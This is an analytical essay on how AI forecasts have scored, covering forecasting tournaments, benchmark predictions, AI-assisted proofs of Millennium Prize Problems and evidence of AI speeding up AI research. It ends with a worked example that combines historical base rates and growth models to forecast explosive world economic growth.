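The post's two other arguments are less convincing. It says that arguments of this form have a poor forecasting record, but doesn't tally their successes and failures. It also argues that if historians with full archives can't agree on what ended slavery, nobody should trust a prediction about a system that doesn't exist yet. But explaining an event and predicting one are different skills. Forecasters who extrapolated the falling cost of solar panels did very well without agreeing on why it fell.

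In a reply to *But AI is Different*, a commenter that describes itself as an autonomous AI agent points out that if nobody can be confident that AI escapes a reference class, nobody can be confident that it belongs in one either. People who rely on precedent can also protect their view, by calling each new achievement just another tool. The commenter concludes that wide uncertainty about something so dangerous is a reason for caution. As with vaccines and school closures, that follows only if the expected harm the precautions prevent outweighs their downsides.

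Another commenter accepts that the history of technology is a good guide to how AI will spread through the economy, but not to whether AI can automate all human cognitive work. The commenter's reason is that nobody ever had a clear account of how electricity or television would do that, whereas for AI there is one. This is a better argument than "AI is different" because it gives a mechanism and limits the claim to one outcome. Earlier machines left people with valuable work because they couldn't reason or use language, and researchers can measure how far AI now can. But the argument supports a forecast about what AI will be able to do. It doesn't show that growth will increase tenfold or that people will lose control, and for risks of that kind the commenter admits that reasoning from concepts is merely the best method available.

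Forecasters who compare AI with electricity and those who expect a self-improvement loop could both say in advance what would make them change their reference class. Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that long timelines need revision: AI systems complete software projects of several weeks on their own, and more than half of AI research is substantially automated. The first group could agree to count these as evidence against the electricity comparison. The second could agree to return to that comparison if neither has happened by 2035.

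## How forecasts of AI have scored so far

Many early predictions of human-level AI were for dates that passed without it. Since 2022, forecasters have underestimated AI more often than they have overestimated it, at least on tests of what it can do.

### Early predictions

In 1957 the economist Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, forty years after the chess prediction. In 1985, when his second prediction came due, machines could still do only a small part of human work.

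Simon had some evidence that his mechanism worked, because he and his colleagues had written a program that proved theorems in elementary logic. But the mechanism was far too weak to produce the outcome he predicted, and he had no long record of progress to extrapolate.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions closely resembled those of non-experts, and both resembled predictions that had already failed. This suggests that people were choosing a span of time that felt comfortable rather than calculating a date. The review doesn't include a success rate, because many of the dates were still in the future and people who think AI is centuries away seldom publish predictions.

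Sceptics made bad predictions too. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat people at the board game Go, but it took 19 years.

### The 2022 tournament

These old predictions are anecdotes, and few came with a probability. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides much better data because its organisers fixed the questions in advance. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They made their forecasts between June and October 2022, and 38 of the questions had answers by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

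The full list had 172 questions about dangers such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. On AI, participants forecast scores on three standard tests and the date when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

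| Result that AI reached | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold-medal level by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3 percent gets a Brier score of 0.95 and the other group's 8.6 percent gets 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible score.

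Each of the four results was between two and four times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. The same language models, or closely related ones, produced all four results, so faster progress than expected would affect all of them. The overall ratio in favour of the experts' view of AI is therefore probably much nearer to the two to four from a single result than to the product of all four ratios, about 65 to 1, which would be right only if the results were independent. The forecasts closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which set off a rush of investment that few people had predicted.

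Both groups were too optimistic about two climate technologies, and the experts were further off than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000, about 60 times the actual amount.

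In both fields, the specialists expected more change than the superforecasters did. The specialists were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate, so anyone who learned from the AI questions to trust specialists who predict change would have done badly on hydrogen.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat a no-change forecast or a trend extrapolation. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, and simple rules do well on those. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change forecast and no evidence that it beat the trend extrapolation.

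The organisers also compared forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. A person's record on hydrogen prices and test scores is therefore little help in judging their estimate of the risk from AI. More of the questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent.

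### People who expected fast progress

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, analysed forecasts for the end of 2025 from a survey by the website AI Digest. AI Digest had recruited most of the 421 forecasters through its newsletter and social media. Half of the forecasters thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, like human extinction.

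If these people had simply been carried away by enthusiasm, their forecasts should have been much too high. Mostly they weren't:

| Test | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
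| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

(Two tests have a second starting score because OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while people were still making forecasts.)

A no-change forecast would have been badly wrong on nearly every row. The forecasts were too high only on SWE-bench Verified. On Cybench they were 20 points too low, partly because some forecasters noted that the test was hard and did not extend its trend. Forecasters could also give a range they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. Depending on the test, 70 to 87 percent of these ranges contained it, which is good calibration.

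The enthusiasts aren't necessarily better forecasters than the people in the 2022 tournament. They were forecasting one year ahead instead of nearly three, and they already had two years of rapid improvement to extrapolate. They also reacted strongly to news. Before o3, their median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30 percent below the eventual result, and afterwards it was about 10 percent above.

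The forecasters were less accurate about the danger ratings that OpenAI gives its own models. They gave a 60 percent chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, 65 percent that the rating for a model's ability to act on its own would do the same, and 30 percent that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. All three happened. The average Brier score is 0.26, about the same as for a forecast of 50 percent on every question. On the weapons question, many had doubted that a model could give much help to someone with only basic biology training.

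People with different views of the future were again about equally accurate. Those who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 predicted the results of the five tests slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Two people can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree about how much the tests have to do with replacing human workers.

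### The expert panel

A third project surveys the same people repeatedly, which shows how experts respond to evidence. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers who have answered regular surveys since the summer of 2025. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

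The panel rates AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is a technology of the millennium. The surveys' examples are agriculture and the Industrial Revolution, so this level is the closest to transformative AI. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

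According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, people who answered in both summer 2025 and April or May 2026 changed their average ratings as follows:

| Group | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Superforecasters changed their forecasts the most and nearly matched the experts. In the later survey, experts gave level 8 a 35 percent chance and levels 9 and 10 a combined 35 percent. The median expert also gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, compared with 2047 for superforecasters.

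The panel's short-term forecasts went out of date almost at once. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent at the end of 2030. A new OpenAI model reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A commenter points out that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems, when the leading models had previously solved one each, so the test is a crude measure. Even so, AI took weeks to reach a level that the median expert had expected to take five years.

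Something similar happened in spring 2026 with forecasts of a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's *time horizon* is the length of software task it completes 80 percent of the time, where length is the time a human expert needs. The longest time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

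Experts could reasonably change their long-term views only slightly after a large surprise on a test, if they think the test reveals little about the economy. The weight they gave to AI barely improving is harder to defend. In 2025 the average expert put 28 percent on a "slow" scenario, in which AI in 2030 would be little better than in 2025. (The question asked what share of the panel would choose that description in 2030, so 28 percent isn't strictly a probability.) Events in mathematics have since made that scenario look much less likely.

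### Two Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast whether AI would solve another or substantially help to do so. According to the panel's report, *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert put the chance at 10 percent by the end of 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. For 2030, the top quarter of experts gave at least 50 percent and the bottom quarter 10 percent or less.

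Many of the experts with low forecasts argued from the base rate of one problem solved in 25 years. At that rate, the chance that anyone solves another by the end of 2030 is 1 − e^(−5.3/25), or about 19 percent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland prefers to count from when mathematicians first posed the problems, on average about a century ago. One solution in a hundred years gives a chance of only about 5 percent. Most of the experts with high forecasts either ignored the base rate or made the novelty claim that AI had fundamentally changed the situation.

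AI solved two of the problems within 15 months of the survey. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that the company's AI agents had proved that the equations for fluid motion can break down. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had worked on it with the company's model Claude.

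The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent programs had checked the reasoning.

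The experts had given this event a 20 percent chance, and it happened more than four years before the deadline. One such result doesn't show that their forecasting was poor, but the error was in the same direction as those on the programming problems and in the 2022 tournament.

The official score may look quite different, because the panel's question resolves as "yes" only if the Clay Institute reports a solution. Mayland noticed that the institute's rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. For the one earlier solution, the process took more than seven. On 25 November, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that the institute had not yet recognized the new proof. The median expert's Brier scores therefore depend on how fast it acts:

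| Deadline | Forecast | Score if Clay has reported a solution | Score if it has not |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| End of 2030 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| End of 2040 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

If the institute follows its full procedure, Mayland's 2027 forecast will earn an almost perfect score even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026. He read the question well. He gave 2 percent for 2027 because of the two-year rule, not because he thought AI would fail, and he gave 40 percent for 2030. The Riemann proof could take especially long to win acceptance because no readable paper exists and written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

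The question also asks five mathematicians to judge whether AI's help was essential. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. People could therefore disagree about that case. There is less room for disagreement about the fluid problem, because OpenAI's agents produced the proof themselves.

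Forecasters in 2025 knew that AI had just reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad, so the mechanism was at work, but they had reason to doubt that it was large enough. One mathematician on the panel sensibly objected that Olympiad problems take an afternoon and need only known techniques, while a Millennium Prize Problem can take a whole career. The president of the Clay Institute had also said in June 2025 that AI was still very far from contributing anything serious.

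On the other side, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Press reports later identified it as the fluid problem. Mayland called Hassabis's statement the biggest influence on his forecast, though he wondered how far to trust a chief executive talking about his own company. Hassabis's estimate was off by about two months, and a different company solved the problem.

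A recent failure would also have been a poor basis for a forecast. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though it had made progress on a related question. The proof was completed three months later.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Better test scores alone don't show that AI will break the historical pattern of technology. The AI Futures Project and others argue that AI will cause a much sharper break by speeding up the research that produces better AI. There is now evidence about whether AI has this effect, but it comes from inside AI companies.

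Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes what METR staff found while working at Anthropic from August to October 2026, when they interviewed employees and examined internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. On an index that combines many tests, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times the earlier rate.

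When METR included models from all developers, the index showed a speed-up of only 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make the later improvement look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its competitors do.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR used the private version to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated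 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents had completed an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

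Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. Either the situation changed quickly or he was using a looser standard than the report.

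A simple formula shows how AI can do a lot of a laboratory's work without making its research much faster. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the work in almost no time and people do the rest at their old pace:

speed of research = 1 / (1 − *s*)

If writing code is a quarter of the work and AI takes over all of it, research goes only 1.33 times as fast. Doubling the speed requires AI to do half of all the work, and a tenfold speed-up requires 90 percent. OpenAI's 46 percent can't be used directly in this calculation, because it covers only tasks of a certain length that researchers chose to hand over. The work also includes waiting for experiments or computer chips, which AI may not shorten.

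METR's estimate is evidence that the mechanism is real at one company, but it doesn't show whether the mechanism is strong enough for a self-improvement loop. If Anthropic's progress doubled in speed and stays at the new rate, that is a change of trend, like the faster growth in books after the printing press. In a loop, each speed-up would bring the next one sooner, so the rate would keep rising. A single comparison between two periods isn't enough to distinguish a loop from a one-time speed-up.

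### Revenue and the wider economy

The AI Digest forecasters, who predicted test scores well, were much too low on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together to be earning $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual rate was $30.4 billion. Only 58 percent of their 80 percent confidence ranges contained the actual figure.

Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was already out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from the correct starting point. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Even people who expected AI to surpass human workers within a few years underestimated how fast its revenue would grow.

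That pace can't continue for long. The three companies' revenue was $30.4 billion at the end of 2025, about a tenth of one percent of American output. Four more years of growth at 4.8-fold a year would bring it to about $16 trillion by the end of 2029, roughly half of what the American economy now produces in a year. The revenue trend is good evidence for a forecast one year ahead, but extending it to 2030 assumes the transformation that is in dispute.

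The forecasters made the opposite mistake about public opinion, expecting 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. About 0.6 percent did, up from about 0.4 percent a year earlier, so a no-change forecast would have been much closer. Some had expected job losses and safety worries to attract far more attention than they did.

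It is too early to score most forecasts about the wider economy. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, up from an estimated 4.1 percent in November 2024. The share had risen to nearly 6 percent by August 2025, and if it keeps rising at that pace, it will reach about 17 percent by the end of 2030. The forecast is therefore only slightly above the trend, though the starting estimate is rough. Early studies of employment have also found no collapse in total jobs. None of these three groups has yet been scored on whether AI will greatly speed up economic growth.

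## Combining precedent and argument in one forecast: a worked example

Will world output grow by 15 percent or more in any year before 2041? The history of growth makes this look very unlikely, but several economic models predict it if AI can do people's jobs. A forecaster who takes both seriously has to combine them into one probability.

### Stating the question

At 3 percent a year, roughly the recent average, world output doubles in 23 years. At 15 percent it doubles in five.

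An economy that has collapsed can grow by 15 percent just by recovering, so the question needs stricter wording. The answer is yes if the world's real output, as measured by the World Bank, is at least 15 percent higher in some calendar year from 2027 to 2040 than in any earlier year.

In the Bank's yearly figures, which begin in 1961, the best years for world growth, such as 1964 and 2021, reached a little over 6 percent, and 2021 was largely a recovery from the pandemic. Single countries have grown much faster. China grew about 15 percent in 1984, and Guyana more than 60 percent in 2022, when its new oil fields were expanding. The closest precedent in a leading economy is the United States, where output rose by 17 to 19 percent a year from 1941 to 1943, though wartime price controls make those figures less reliable. War production had put millions of unemployed people to work. The world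 has no such reserve of idle workers today and, unlike a single country, can't bring in workers from elsewhere.

### The chance if precedent holds

There are 14 years left in which the event could happen. The reference classes for transformative AI give very different chances for that period:

| Reference class | Record | Chance for 2027–2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Years since 1961 | No such growth in 65 years | 17.5% by Laplace's rule |
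| Years since AD 1 | No such growth in 2,025 years | 0.7% by Laplace's rule |
| General-purpose technologies | None of 24 brought such growth | 3.8% by Laplace's rule, with AI as the 25th |
| Changes in world growth, counted by years | Two in about 10,000 years | 0.3% |
| Changes in world growth, counted by doublings | The next is likely within a century | About 10%, if a 70% chance falls evenly over the century |
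| Attempts to build AGI | 70 years without success | 3.7% for AGI alone, with a first-trial probability of 1/300 |

The top two rows both use the fact that such growth has never happened, and differ only in where the count begins. Laplace's rule starts from an even chance in the first year, and 65 years without such growth are too few to correct that high starting point.

The rows on doublings and AGI estimate whether something new will arrive, which is also the claim in the AI argument, so using them here would count the possibility of AI twice. Without them, 1 percent is a reasonable chance of such growth if AI spreads like earlier technologies. Half or twice that figure would also be defensible, but would change the result little.

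### Why growth might explode

Economic growth could become explosive if companies could use their profits to buy computers that do the work of more employees. Tom Davidson made this case in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, which defined explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year. According to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), he tentatively gave it a 30 percent chance this century, provided that someone develops sufficiently advanced AI. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even.

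Their strongest argument concerns feedback between output and ideas. In simplified form:

output = *A* × *K*^β

Here *A* is the level of technology and *K* is everything that investment can increase. New ideas get harder to find as technology advances, but more research spending still helps. From earlier research on American productivity, Erdil and Besiroglu take the figure that 1 percent more research spending eventually raises *A* by about 0.32 percent. Growth speeds up without limit if:

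0.32 + β > 1

Machines and buildings now have a β of about 0.3, so the sum is only 0.62. If AI can do all the work that people do, investment can increase every input except things like land. Doubling *K* would then roughly double output, so β would be close to 1 and the sum would be about 1.32. The condition would hold even if β were only 0.7.

Explosive growth could also happen without any new ideas, if AI workers were cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that output would grow by more than 30 percent a year if the cost of an AI worker were below:

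$150,000 × (share of output invested)^(10/7)

With 20 percent of output invested, the limit on an AI worker's cost is about $15,000. They estimate that the cost is about the same, based on chip prices and a guess at how much computing the human brain does. By the same model, growth of 15 percent requires a cost below about $40,000. If the brain does ten times as much computing as they assumed, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and the argument would fail for now. But they note that chip prices have been halving about every two and a half years, which would bring the cost below $10,000 in a decade. The estimate leaves out the robots that an AI worker would need for physical work such as bricklaying.

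### Weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), by the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, gives the most detailed case for slow growth. It treats every task as a link in a chain, so output depends on the tasks that improve most slowly. Even if AI designs a house in a second, the buyer still has to wait for the foundations to set.

Erdil and Besiroglu use a similar model for a more optimistic argument. Suppose machines do some share of tasks at no cost and without limit, and everyone moves to the remaining tasks. If *f* is the share left to people, and machines and people replace each other about as poorly as the lower estimates for the American economy suggest, output is multiplied by 1/*f*²:

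| Share of tasks automated | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.04 times |
| 50% | 4 times |
| 90% | 100 times |
| 99% | 10,000 times |

Software is about 2 percent of American output, so by this formula unlimited free software would make the country only about 4 percent richer. Automating 90 percent of tasks would raise output a hundredfold. If that took less than 33 years, growth would average more than 15 percent a year. Optimists and sceptics can therefore accept the same formula and disagree about how quickly tasks will be automated.

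The assumption that machines have no limits makes the later rows too generous. If AI increased the work going into each task only tenfold, output could rise at most tenfold. Jones and Tonetti assume more gradual improvement, based on American data showing that machine productivity grew at least 3 percentage points a year faster than worker productivity. If AI continues the historical pattern, they expect growth to reach only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor reports that growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario reaches 13 percent by 2040, just short of the threshold used here, and objects that automation will come sooner than they assume.

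Their numbers are preliminary. They asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each year, a step they call "heroic". A newer model by Davidson and colleagues, which *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes, allows runaway growth despite weak links if automation advances fast enough.

The Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus checked data up to the early 2010s for signs that economic growth was about to explode. If computers were about to replace other inputs, productivity growth should have been speeding up and a growing share of income should have gone to the owners of capital. He found that productivity growth was not speeding up. Capital's share was rising, but so slowly that an explosion would be many decades away. His data predate modern AI, so they are weak evidence about the 2030s, but repeating his tests every year would be a good way to detect a change.

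Governments could also slow AI down. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth permanently. They point out that Britain's bans on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers failed to contain the Industrial Revolution. But those bans lasted for decades, and a ten-year delay would make the answer to this question no.

### The argument on the five tests

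Of the five tests for a novelty claim, the argument clearly passes only the one that asks for a date and a threshold.

The old constraint in this argument is the supply of workers, which AI hasn't removed. AI agents complete many programming and research tasks, but robots still do very little of the work of plumbers and nurses.

The mechanism has begun to work in AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates that doubling research effort doubles the efficiency of AI software 1.2 to 1.9 times. If the figure is above 1, fully automated research would keep accelerating unless something else, such as a shortage of computing power, held it back. If the figure stayed that high, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But the paper finds that the gains from automation are not yet large enough to start this process,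 though newer systems are probably close.

Whether the mechanism is large enough depends on the weak links. The argument does worst on the relevance of its evidence, which is mostly about test scores and software, while the question is about total world output.

### One number from two views

A forecaster who is unsure whether the argument is right can use a *mixture*, which weights the forecast under each view by the chance that the view is correct:

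*P* = *w* × *P*(if the argument is right) + (1 − *w*) × *P*(if precedent holds)

Here, "the argument is right" means that by the mid-2030s AI can do nearly all paid work, including research, more cheaply than people, and that the economy then responds broadly as the growth models predict. Even then, chip shortages, slow construction or regulation could keep growth below 15 percent until 2041, so an illustrative chance of growth reaching 15 percent by then is 40 percent. The chance is 1 percent if precedent holds.

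| Weight on the argument (*w*) | Calculation | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.01 | 4.9% |
| 30% | 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.01 | 12.7% |
| 60% | 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.01 | 24.4% |

At a weight of 30 percent, doubling the precedent figure from 1 to 2 percent adds only 0.7 percentage points to the forecast, while doubling the weight adds almost 12. The 40 percent matters too, since halving it would cut the middle forecast to 6.7 percent. But reasonable people put *w* anywhere from a few percent to well over half, so most of the disagreement about the forecast comes from *w*. Refining the base rate at length while choosing *w* quickly is therefore a poor use of time.

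### How a record should move the weight

Suppose that in mid-2022 a forecaster gave a 1 in 6 chance that sufficiently capable AI would arrive in time, and a 60 percent chance that the economy would respond if it did. Multiplying the two gives a weight of 10 percent. How much should the results of that year's forecasting tournament have changed that weight?

Multiplying each group's probabilities for the four AI results gives about 0.0020 for the domain experts and 0.000031 for the superforecasters. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio of 65, which assumes the results are independent. If all four reflect a single surprise, they should count as one result, and the typical ratio for one result is the fourth root of 65, about 2.8.

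The right ratio lies between these figures. The results were closely related, but a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad added some evidence beyond success on multiple-choice questions, so 2.8 is probably a little low. If each pair of results has a correlation of 0.5, the four carry about as much information as 1.6 independent ones, which gives a ratio of roughly 65^(1.6/4), or 5.3.

| How the results count | Likelihood ratio | Chance of capable AI in time | Weight | Forecast |
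|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the results | None | 17% | 10% | 4.9% |
| As one result | 2.8 | 36% | 22% | 9.4% |
| As 1.6 results | 5.3 | 51% | 31% | 13.0% |
| As four results | 65 | 93% | 56% | 22.7% |

The update changes only the chance of capable AI. The 60 percent for the economy's response stays the same because a score in a mathematics contest gives almost no evidence about how fast companies build factories. The ratio of 2.8 may be too high, since the experts' forecasts only roughly represent the view that AI will soon do nearly all work.

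The update should not be applied to other fields. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the experts were further off than the superforecasters on the tournament's hydrogen and carbon capture questions, and there the update would have moved a forecast in the wrong direction. Growth of 15 percent would require building power stations, factories and robots extremely fast, so in that respect it is more like carbon capture than a test score.

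### Averaging several models or adjusting one

The mixture averages two models, but a forecaster can also start from one base rate and adjust it for the evidence. Moving from 1 percent to 13 percent this way takes a likelihood ratio of about 15, which means today's evidence about AI would have to be about 15 times as likely in a world heading for explosive growth as in a world that isn't. A forecaster who finds that implausible should lower *w*.

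In *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser recommends using both precedent and argument. To choose a restaurant in a strange city, he would combine online reviews, a friend's opinion and his own liking for Asian food, giving more weight to whichever usually predicts his enjoyment best. He would then adjust for special facts, such as having just eaten a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour. Averaging protects against a badly chosen reference class because different models' errors partly cancel out. It helps much less if the models share an error, as all models fitted to the same growth data might.

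Adjustment works well when the cause is as clear as the fruit's effect, but causes are often clearer afterwards. Muehlhauser's example of a successful inside view is the end of the steady rise in single-processor speeds around 2004, which engineers could have foreseen from the heat that faster chips produced. When a commenter asked whether anyone had predicted it, a researcher who had looked into this for Muehlhauser replied that industry reports warned of the problem well in advance, but that he had found nobody who predicted that speeds would stop rising. The reports' targets for chip speed stayed far too high until 2007.

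Another comment points out that standard Bayesian averaging assumes exactly one of the models is true, so as data accumulate it can put nearly all the weight on the least bad of several wrong ones. In this example, AI might raise world growth to 7 percent, which fits neither view. The forecaster could give 25 percent to explosive growth, 50 percent to precedent, and 25 percent to this middle case, and assume a 3 percent chance of reaching the threshold in the middle case. The forecast would then fall from 13 percent to about 11 percent.

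### What economists and superforecasters expect

The best available check is a survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 superforecasters about the American economy. They also asked for forecasts in a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030.

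| | Economists | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of the rapid scenario | 14.0% | 16.1% | 12.6% |
| Median forecast of yearly growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| The same, in the rapid scenario | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Chance of growth above 10%, 2045–2049 | 0.9% | 1.4% | 0.4% |

The bottom row is the closest match to the question, though it covers one country and a later period, and it uses a five-year average, which is harder to raise than a single year's figure. All three groups are far below 13 percent.

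The economists' estimates are lower than the example's at both steps. They gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance and, within it, a 5 percent chance of growth above 10 percent, for a total of 0.7 percent. The example above gives capable AI a 51 percent chance and explosive growth after it a 24 percent chance (0.6 × 0.4). Its chance of capable AI is about 3.7 times the economists' figure, partly because it allows several more years, and its chance of explosive growth after that is about 4.8 times theirs. Karger and colleagues likewise found that experts disagree more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive.

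According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the superforecasters of 2022 gave a 13 percent chance of AGI by 2070 and a 3.8 percent chance that world output would exceed its previous peak by 15 percent in some year by then. If such growth requires AGI, their forecasts imply roughly a 29 percent chance of that growth given AGI. This is close to the 24 percent in the example, so their forecasts differed from it mainly on AI, where their record has been poor.

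In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, many economists explained their forecasts by pointing to the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity. Some also expected shortages of energy and chips, and doubted that a developed economy could sustain growth above 10 percent because none ever had. The economists' forecasts varied widely around the median. Bayesian Investor, a superforecaster who describes taking part in the survey in *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040.

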